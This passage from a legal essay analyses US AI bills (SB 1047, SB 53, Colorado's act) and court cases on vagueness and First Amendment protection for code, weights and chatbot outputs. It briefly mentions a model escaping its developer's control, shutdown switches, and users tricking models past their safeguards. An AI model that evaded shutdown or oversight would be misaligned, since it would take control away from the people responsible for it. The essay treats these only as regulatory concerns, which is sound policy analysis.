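- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks

The comparison with other developers makes industry custom relevant but, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, not decisive. A company with the best protocol in the industry could still lose. The March draft relied much more on outside guidance. It required developers without a safety determination to implement industry best practices and guidance from NIST and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Division would also have proposed jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. The August amendments dropped the Division and required developers only to consider guidance. This pleased companies that feared a new regulator, but it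 also left them without an office that could have told them what reasonable care meant.

### When the Attorney General could sue

Under the March and June drafts, the Attorney General could sue over any violation, even if it had caused no injury, but a judge could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committees' summaries list no such condition for the civil penalties, which ran up to 10% of the cost of developing the model (excluding labour) for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The June draft covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, so the maximum penalty for a first violation was at least $10 million, even if the violation was a poor protocol that had caused no harm.

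Anthropic, whose models the bill would have covered, objected to this in a July 2024 letter. It argued that the state should not punish companies for their safety practices before any harm occurred, when nobody yet knew which practices worked best, and that the quality of a company's protocol should count after a catastrophe. The August version adopted much of this, reserving the large penalties for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction over other violations.

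The amendments also removed the threat of perjury, so a developer that misjudged its model would no longer have risked a criminal charge over its certificate. This also matters for vagueness, because courts require criminal laws to be more precise than civil ones.

### Whether the bill added to the common law

Wiener answered critics by pointing out that anyone injured by a model could already sue its developer under tort law, whereas his bill left enforcement of its safety duties to the Attorney General. According to the Senate committee, the bill's duties added to existing ones without replacing them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry and said the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

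Opponents thought the bill created a new liability. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued that it would hold developers responsible for what strangers did with their models and so discourage companies from releasing weights openly. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

Wiener was right that the standard was old, but the bill would have changed how it worked. The bill's duty did not require an injured plaintiff, as a negligence suit does, and the bill forbade some releases outright instead of leaving courts to judge them afterward. The March and June drafts also let courts disregard the boundaries between a developer and its affiliates if the company had set up those boundaries to escape liability. The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs, because under California's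 Evidence Code courts presume that a person who breaks a statute was careless if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute aimed to prevent. A victim could then have pointed to a missing protocol without first persuading a jury that careful developers write one.

In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's coverage and did not take up this dispute. He wrote that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But in a passage reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he wrote that the state should not settle for a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".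 These objections do not rule out a duty of reasonable care, and a bill with different coverage might have kept one.

### Other wordings

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, kept only the strictest part of SB 1047's formula. It imposed no general duty of care but prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It listed no factors for judging when a risk was unreasonable. Governor Hochul's objection about a lack of specificity fits this prohibition well, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the prohibition.

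Colorado's SB 24-205 gave companies more help. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination, and it placed a parallel duty on deployers, the businesses that use the systems. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that developers also had to disclose how they trained a system and what discrimination might arise from its intended uses. A developer that met these specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the Attorney General sued, the developer could produce its documentation, and the state would then have to prove that the developer had still failed to use reasonable care.

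The law added a defence for companies that found and fixed a violation themselves, for example through internal testing, and otherwise followed NIST's AI framework or an equivalent. Choi's criticism that NIST's document is underdetermined applies to this defence too, because a company could not be sure in advance that a court would find it had complied.

SB 53 relies on disclosure and imposes no general duty of care towards the public, but one provision of the enacted law still uses a reasonableness standard. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer publishes that its model gives little help to weapon builders and later research proves it wrong, it has a defence as long as its tests supported the statement at the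 time. A developer that sincerely believed the statement but had not tested the model would probably have no defence.

A legislature can also let someone outside the government judge a developer's care. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. An early version would have let private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. This resembles Ball's proposal to give developers protection from tort suits in exchange for certification. Legislatures often amend such bills heavily before passing them, so the early version does not show what legal effect a certificate has under the enacted law.

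The legal form of the protection affects how easily a victim can win. A full defence ends the victim's case even if the certifier was lax. A rebuttable presumption like Colorado's lets the victim prove carelessness despite the paperwork. If a certificate is only evidence, as a good protocol would have been under SB 1047, the jury can give it little weight. Stronger protection makes the law more predictable for developers, but it puts more trust in certifiers, who may depend on the developers for business.

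### The vagueness test

The Constitution forbids the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts infer from this that a law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Arbitrary enforcement is a danger even to a company with expert lawyers, because nobody can predict how officials will act when they have no standard to follow.

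How much clarity a law needs depends on what it regulates. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, explaining that economic regulation faces a looser test because businesses can fairly be expected to read the laws that affect them and can often ask the regulator for clarification. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when penalties are civil, because they do less damage than prison. A requirement that the violator acted knowingly can make up for some vagueness. Laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech face a stricter test, because people who cannot tell what is forbidden will stay silent to be safe.

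Words such as "reasonable" and "risk" have passed in some cases and failed in others.

| Case | Words at issue | Kind of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nash v. United States* (1913) | Restraint of trade, which courts read as unreasonable restraint | Criminal | Valid |
| *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914) | A price above or below a product's "real value" | Criminal | Invalid |
| *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921) | An "unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" for necessities | Criminal | Invalid |
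| *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) | Items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs | Business licence backed by fines | Valid |
| *Johnson v. United States* (2015) | A crime with "a serious potential risk of physical injury" | Criminal sentencing | Invalid |
| *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) | A crime with a "substantial risk" of physical force | Deportation | Invalid |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) | Uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being | Civil penalties | Probably invalid |

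*Nash* is the best precedent for a duty of reasonable care. The defendants ran a turpentine business and faced criminal punishment under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law. They argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument because the law often makes a person's fate depend on estimating a matter of degree as a jury later will. A man who kills someone by acting rashly may be guilty of a serious crime or of none, depending on how obvious a jury thinks the danger was. (The Court reversed the convictions for a different reason, a mistake in the jury instructions.)

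A year later the Court reached the opposite result in *International Harvester*, again in an opinion by Holmes. Kentucky punished companies that agreed on a price different from the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a normal, competitive market. That market was imaginary, so both businesses and juries had to guess what the price would have been. The grocer in *Cohen Grocery* had a similar problem, since the law did not specify what his sugar prices should be compared with.

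*Johnson* concerned a federal law that lengthened the sentences of repeat offenders. To decide whether an earlier conviction counted, judges imagined the ordinary version of that crime and estimated how dangerous it was, ignoring what the offender had actually done. The Court found that the law gave them no way to settle either how to picture the ordinary crime or how much risk was enough, and that these two gaps together made it too vague. The Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. *Dimaya* extended the ruling to an immigration statute with the same structure.

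*Dimaya* also weakens the assumption that civil laws always face a looser vagueness test. Four justices applied the strict test because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, went further, noting that many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal ones. A developer facing a fine of tens of millions of dollars would almost certainly make the same argument.

### Children's privacy and *NetChoice v. Bonta*

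The most useful recent ruling for AI companies is about children's privacy. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, kept part of the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code blocked. The law barred online businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The penalties were up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

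California offered clear examples, such as connecting a child with an abuser. Judge Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, answered that these were extreme cases and that the hard ones involved lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. The law referred to "a child", so a business with millions of young users could be liable because one of them reacted badly. The phrase "reason to know" did not resolve the vagueness, because a company may know exactly what its product does and still not know whether the effect counts as a material detriment.

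The state also tried to rely on a settled term from family law. The design code allowed some uses of data that were in "the best interests of children", and family courts decide custody according to the best interests of the child. The court replied that a custody judge studies one child in detail, whereas a business must decide in advance for every child who might use its service. A phrase that is clear in one field may therefore be vague in another. Opponents of a statutory duty of care could make the same argument about negligence, which juries apply to one accident with all the facts before them.

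That argument probably goes too far. Negligence law has always required companies that design products for millions of strangers to think ahead. A better guide from the same litigation is the design code's requirement that businesses estimate users' ages "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of their data practices. The trial judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to succeed in challenging this provision as vague. (The Ninth Circuit sent the provision back to her for further analysis of the free-speech claim.) The provision combines reasonableness with risk, as AI bills do, but the task is clear because everyone understands what age means.

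### "Catastrophic risk", "reasonably foreseeable" and the compute threshold

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves little doubt about what harm counts. It sets thresholds for casualties and damage, and it covers only listed kinds of event, including expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition is less clear about how likely the harm must be, since it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no percentage.

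A developer could invoke *Johnson*, because it too must estimate a risk and decide whether it is large enough. But the developer would assess a model it has built and can test, while the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a typical crime. *International Harvester* is the more troubling precedent, because estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened depends partly on guesses about how criminals will behave. Even so, SB 53 is fairly safe from a vagueness challenge. The term mainly determines what a framework must discuss, so a company that is unsure whether a risk is material can include it. The good-faith exception also protects a company that makes an honest and reasonable misjudgment in a public statement.

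A prohibition on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" is more open to a vagueness challenge. A developer cannot comply by writing an extra paragraph, and if it misjudges the risk it could lose a product or face a large fine. A court would probably still uphold such a rule if it carried only civil penalties. Federal consumer law already requires manufacturers to report a product promptly once they have information suggesting that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and it leaves the initial judgment to them. The rule would be less likely to survive if it threatened prison, or if courts treated the release of a model as speech.

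"Reasonably foreseeable" is even safer from a vagueness challenge, because negligence law has used the idea for generations. But *NetChoice* shows that a law with such a phrase is still too vague if nobody can tell which harm the company is supposed to foresee.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is the clearest of these terms because a developer can calculate how much computing power it will use before training starts. SB 1047's March draft was less clear because it also covered models with similar performance on "commonly used benchmarks", without specifying which benchmarks or how similar. The June draft replaced that test with a training cost of $100 million, as reasonably assessed by the developer. A clear threshold can still be badly chosen, as Newsom thought SB 1047's was, but that does not make it vague. A challenger who objects only that the number makes no sense faces rational basis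 review.

### The vagueness claim in *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, covering twelve listed topics. xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it could not tell whether the summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", so a dataset could be a single website or everything public on the internet. The summary must include the listed topics but is "not limited to" them. One passage refers to data used to train a model, while another refers to data used in its development, which xAI called a much larger set.

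Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. He found that a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has accepted standards with no list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably enough. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

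That last point is weaker than it sounds, since a company can use a word confidently and still not know how finely the state wants it to divide its data. Bernal left open xAI's best argument, about the difference between training and development, because he thought it needed more evidence of the legislature's intent and the industry's usage. He declined to decide whether developers must report on systems they license from others, because xAI had not alleged that it licensed any. xAI had published a short disclosure the day after it sued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) notes, and that partial compliance helped it show a credible threat of enforcement.

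Bernal could not consider *NetChoice* in his order because the Ninth Circuit decided it eight days later. (Adam Sieff, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, worked for the challengers in both cases.) The decision helps xAI less than it might seem, because whether a summary gives the source and dates of a dataset is a question of fact, unlike whether distraction harms a child. AB 2013 is unclear mostly about how much detail suffices, which the state could settle with guidance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI argued its appeal on November 18 and that the court had published no decision ten days later.

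### The vagueness claim in *xAI v. Weiser*

xAI's suit against Colorado attacks reasonable care itself. The company listed the phrase among the terms that SB 24-205 failed to define adequately, together with "algorithmic discrimination" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system", as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports. It also objected to "historical discrimination", a term from an exception for efforts to increase diversity or redress such discrimination. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the law, and xAI argued that the vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement", in words quoted in Mealey’s' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*.

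The objection to "reasonable care" looks like the weakest of these claims. In *Nash*, the Court allowed criminal punishment under a vaguer standard, and Colorado listed steps companies could take to be presumed compliant. The objection to "historical discrimination" is stronger because the law did not settle which groups or periods counted, so a company relying on the exception could not know whether it was protected.

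No court has ruled on any of this. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The case continues because an agreed order of April 27 also covers any replacement passed in the same session. Under the order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The Attorney General may not bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. Companies could therefore violate the new law without consequence for some time after it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for October 26, according to Mills, and the docket showed no request from xAI by mid-November. If xAI renews its vagueness claim, it will have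 to challenge the wording of the new statute and the rules.

### Flexible standards and fixed rules

Under vagueness doctrine, legislatures have wide latitude to choose between standards, such as reasonable care, and fixed rules, such as a required test. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice depends largely on how often a situation recurs. A rule is harder to write, because the legislature must decide in advance what the law requires, but it is easier to apply. With a standard, that decision waits until a case arises. A fixed speed limit makes sense because millions of people drive the same roads every day. Only a handful of companies release frontier models, and each release raises new problems, which favours a standard.

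The pace of the technology also favors a general standard. If a statute had named the best safety tests of 2024, developers would now be running tests that current models pass or fail for reasons nobody foresaw at the time. They could also have trained their models to do well on those tests. What a duty of reasonable care requires changes as knowledge advances, without a new vote in the legislature.

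But a standard can leave developers uncertain about what the law requires. A developer may learn only from a judgment that its precautions were inadequate, and by then it may have trained its next two models in the same way. It may hold back a useful product out of caution, or its lawyers may recommend doing whatever its competitors do. An open-ended standard also gives an Attorney General more room than fixed rules do to choose targets for political reasons, which is a real concern with an industry this prominent.

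Colorado sensibly combines a flexible duty with a more definite presumption. Companies that want certainty can follow the listed steps, while the state can still act against one that completes the paperwork but ignores an obvious danger. *Hoffman Estates* suggests adding an office that answers companies' questions before they act. SB 1047 would have been easier to defend against a vagueness challenge, and probably easier to obey, if it had kept the Frontier Model Division or something like it.

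SB 53 avoids most of the vagueness problem by having each company write its own rules, since a developer can hardly claim it had no notice of a commitment it drafted. But the developer can draft that commitment loosely. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" before release is as vague as anything in SB 1047, and the vagueness makes it harder for the state to enforce the promise against the company.

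## When a rule on building or releasing AI restricts speech

The First Amendment usually gives a developer a more promising constitutional argument than vagueness does, because the developer can describe its code, its training choices and its chatbot's answers as speech. A court first asks whether the rule restricts speech. If it does not, the court applies rational basis review. A rule that singles out speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, unless the speech falls into an unprotected category such as true threats or incitement. A rule that burdens speech only as a side effect of regulating something else faces intermediate scrutiny.

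The arguments for protecting code, training choices and outputs differ, and a developer could win on one and lose on another.

### Source code and model weights

In the 1990s the federal government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, needed an export licence to publish it online. He sued, arguing that the program was a form of academic expression. A federal trial court agreed in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel did the same in 1999. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

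Two other appeals courts also treated code as speech but limited its protection because of what code does when it runs. *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for his students. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes machines work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated the program as speech because a trained reader could learn from it, but upheld an order to remove it because the law targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than what a reader might learn.

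A frontier model has ordinary source code, which these cases cover, but most of its value lies in its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a person. Researchers can explain only part of what these numbers do. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI.) Mark and Scher rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. But the Ninth Circuit panel left that question open because Snuffle did not involve object code, and *Corley* suggests that object code can be speech too.

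A better argument for their conclusion is that object code starts as something a person wrote, whereas nobody expresses an idea by setting a particular weight. A university laboratory could answer that it publishes weights, as it publishes data, so that other researchers can test its findings. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because even if weights are speech, a rule about what they let a computer do resembles the rule in *Corley*, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny.

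### Training choices as editorial judgment

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to carry and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper editor does. The law professor Eugene Volokh extends this idea to AI in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024). He argues that a company guides its model's answers, as a publisher guides a newspaper, when it picks training data, fine-tunes the model and builds in safeguards. Corbin Barthold, a litigation fellow at the internet trade group NetChoice, said at a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that a developer decides whether its chatbot has a sense of humour and how firmly it pushes back when a user seems to be wrong. xAI went further in its suit against Colorado, arguing that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression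 (Clark, 2026, *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More*).

*Moody* offers limited support for these claims. The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment covers feeds based only on users' behavior, and four justices had doubts about AI in particular. Volokh quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company simply tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, observed that programmers often do not understand why their models make the decisions they do. A developer also never sees most of its model's answers, unlike an editor, who can read an article before printing it.

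The analogy could also protect too much. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) concede in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that companies influence their own speech through many decisions, including whom they hire, and that the First Amendment presumably does not shield all of them. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the September panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not. A rule against chatbots that flatter their users would interfere with the kind of choice Barthold described, but a rule requiring developers to test whether their models can attack a power grid would not, because a developer expresses no opinion by skipping the test.

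In August 2026 a federal trial court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking content but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which condemns the ruling. That distinction may help to sort these choices. If other courts adopted it, a developer's strongest claim would concern what it trains a model to refuse, since refusing most resembles blocking. This would be a problem for the many safety laws that aim to make models refuse more.

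In a commentary published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer add that developers cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. Training a model to one state's standards may therefore change the answers people get everywhere. This argument strengthens the case against rules on a model's tone or opinions. It is less persuasive when a company can comply by adding a filter after training, as xAI did when it disabled one Grok feature for Minnesota users only.

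### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Current AI programs have no constitutional rights, so any claim that their outputs are protected has to rely on a person's rights. Volokh and colleagues consider three possibilities. The developer may be speaking through the model, though they admit that this is hard to maintain when the developer could not predict the answer. The user may be speaking when he edits and publishes what the model wrote. Finally, using a chatbot may be protected because it can help the user speak later, which is the reason courts already protect people who record the police in public.

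Volokh and colleagues put most weight on the user's right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. Similarly, a state could not ban Aristotle's books, even though Aristotle has no constitutional rights. Volokh and colleagues argue that if a state barred chatbots from criticising the government, users would lose arguments that might have changed their minds, regardless of whether a person or a machine composed them.

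Even if the First Amendment protects AI speech, companies could still be liable for some of it. As AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out, the First Amendment does not cover incitement, true threats or obscenity. It also allows defamation suits. If a model falsely accuses a politician of a crime, the politician would ordinarily have to prove that the company knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Volokh thinks the politician might succeed if he had alerted the company to the accusation and it then took no reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it.

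Other scholars deny that AI outputs are speech in the constitutional sense. Lawfare distinguishes several arguments for this view. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that speech requires a speaker who knows what he is saying as he says it, and that no human knows in advance what a model will output. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack the intent to communicate.

Salib (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He advises the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Salib argues that a developer does not convey a message through a general-purpose chatbot, because it built the system to say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought of or would reject. The user is not the speaker either, since people ask questions to hear something they had not already thought. A corporation's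 speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company is not speaking if none of them is. Salib concludes that if anyone is speaking, it is the AI, which has no rights.

That leaves listeners, and Salib argues that a right to listen is weak when the speaker has no rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused to let him in. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal because officials had a legitimate reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California stop journalists from choosing particular prisoners to interview face to face. Salib infers that the government needs only a genuine and legitimate reason to restrict a model's outputs. Alternatively, he would treat outputs as tools for speech, like loudspeakers, which the government may regulate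 under intermediate scrutiny. On either view, he expects most well-drafted safety rules to survive.

The level of scrutiny matters to Salib because users can often trick a model into giving answers that its developer trained it to withhold. He therefore wants regulators to be able to act when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, since that suggests someone could coax it into explaining how to make the nerve agent VX. Strict scrutiny leaves little room for such a margin of safety. The test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which governs speech that encourages crime, would be even harder to meet. It allows punishment only if the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to do so, and a developer whose safeguards fail has no such intent.

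Salib is more convincing about speakers than about listeners. The scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Kleindienst* as an immigration case, and the Supreme Court used it that way in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), to limit how closely judges review decisions to exclude foreigners. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation over his politics. But the organiser already lived in the United States, and immigration law has long treated residents better than people asking to enter, so *Bridges* fits Sunstein's reading equally well. *Pell* arose in a prison, where judges also defer to officials. *Lamont* is closer to the situation of a chatbot user because it concerned ordinary people receiving material at home. Salib sees it as a case about forcing dissidents to identify themselves, but the Court based its decision on the addressees'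 First Amendment rights.

Salib also doubts that *Kleindienst* would justify rules that single out a viewpoint. He may therefore be closer to Volokh and colleagues on a ban on criticising the government than their papers' titles suggest. They disagree more about politically neutral rules on dangerous information, the rules that matter most for AI safety.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia*, the Florida suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The company compared its chatbots to non-player characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courthouse News reported that it also cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons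 & Dragons. The company also invoked the public's right to receive protected speech.

Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to a news report carried by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University). The two findings are hard to reconcile, since a right to receive speech is of little use if the chatbot produces none, but they make more sense if she was waiting for evidence. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued in a brief that model outputs lack human intent and that the court needed a factual record before ruling on the First Amendment.

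Conway let the product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction may be more useful to other courts than her remark about words. A company can verify ages without changing anything a chatbot says to adults. The distinction is harder to apply to a claim that the chatbot was too affectionate, because the defect is then in what it said.

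Free-speech advocates attacked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it is wrong. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says that she reached her conclusion "in the teeth of law and logic". The case settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling. The settlement was part of a package that also covered similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*.

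The next ruling may come in a suit against OpenAI by a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting in which her husband died. She has told a federal court that the company cannot rely on the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case is closer than *Garcia* to what AI safety laws address, because it involves alleged help with violence against others.

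### Function and expression

Courts can often avoid deciding whether a machine speaks by asking what a rule is meant to prevent. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man had burned his draft card on the steps of a courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a law against destroying the cards. It said that a law may burden expression incidentally if four conditions hold:

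- the government has the power to enact it
- it furthers an important or substantial interest
- that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression
- the burden on expression is no greater than the interest requires

The government wanted the cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, whatever anyone meant by burning them.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a state law fell on the wrong side of this line. Pharmacies were selling records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used the records to plan their sales visits. Vermont barred both practices unless the doctor consented, though researchers could still use the data. The state defended the law as a regulation of conduct and argued that the records were a commodity. The Court struck down the law because it singled out marketing and disfavoured particular speakers. The Court also said that creating and spreading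 information is speech, so a state will not win simply by calling an AI model a product.

*Sorrell* did not limit ordinary regulation of conduct, however. The Court repeated that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", even though the sign is speech, because the law regulates hiring.

For AI, it helps to trace how the harm would occur. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, patients can suffer without anyone reading or believing anything. If a chatbot spreads a lie about a candidate, the harm depends on voters believing it. Instructions for a weapon are harder to classify because someone has to read them, but the danger lies in what the reader then builds, not in a change of opinion.

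### A shutdown switch, stolen weights and biological weapons

A duty to build in a shutdown capability, as SB 1047 would have required, is easy to defend. It applies whatever the model writes, and it serves to stop a system that has escaped control. A developer could object that switching off a model deprives users of its answers. But requiring a switch takes nothing from users until someone presses it, just as requiring an emergency stop on a printing press does not censor a newspaper. (An order to press it raises separate questions about prior restraint.)

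The duty would become much heavier if it extended to copies that other people had downloaded. A developer cannot switch those off, so it could comply only by keeping the weights private. If weights are speech, the state would have to show under *O'Brien* that a restriction that broad was necessary. It might be able to show this for a model that could do great damage on its own, but it probably could not for every model above a computing threshold.

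A duty to protect weights against theft probably does not restrict speech. A company that wants to keep its weights secret is not trying to communicate anything with them, and a thief has no First Amendment right to steal them. *Sorrell* does not help the developer, because the pharmacies in that case wanted to share their data. A court would probably apply rational basis review and readily uphold the rule. The analysis changes if a security law also forbids the developer to publish the weights. The state would then be stopping a willing publisher, as in *Bernstein*, and could not describe the law as a rule against theft.

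A duty to prevent help with biological weapons comes closest to regulating speech, since an official has to read the model's answer to know whether the developer has broken the rule. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which a city kept adult cinemas out of certain areas. The Supreme Court treated the rule as content-neutral because the city aimed to prevent crime, even though the rule depended on which films a cinema showed. By the same reasoning, a state that restricts recipes for pathogens is trying to prevent mass death, not suppress ideas. But that reasoning is hard to reconcile with the later *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, in which the Court struck down a sign ordinance regardless of the town's motives. Courts have mostly confined *Renton* to adult businesses, so a legislature would be unwise to depend on it.

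The rule could still survive strict scrutiny. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling aim. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than *O'Brien*'s and still upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful methods. Instructions for making a pathogen are far more dangerous than that advice. But the ban in *Holder* covered only people who knowingly worked with a designated group, whereas a chatbot usually has no information about who is asking.

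*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) has a similar limit. A federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed its instructions and murdered three people. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede that.

The outcome would therefore depend on how narrowly the legislature drafted the duty. A ban on answering questions about viruses would fail, because students and doctors need the answers. A duty to prevent substantial help with making a weapon, beyond what textbooks and search engines already offer, would have a good chance of surviving. Salib advises regulators to leave chemistry teaching alone and focus on material assistance. The margin of safety he proposes, which would penalize explaining tear gas or rat poison, would be the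 most vulnerable part under strict scrutiny. A legislature could get some of the same protection by requiring developers to test how easily users can defeat their safeguards. That requirement would regulate how reliable the safeguards are, whereas Salib's penalties would apply to particular answers.

The speech claim weakens further when a model takes actions on its own. At the September panel, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks chatbots clearly involve speech interests, left open how far the First Amendment applies to an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. It presumably has little bearing on an agent that orders DNA or runs laboratory equipment. A rule on those actions would regulate conduct, even though the agent carries them out by producing text.

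### Montana's deepfake law

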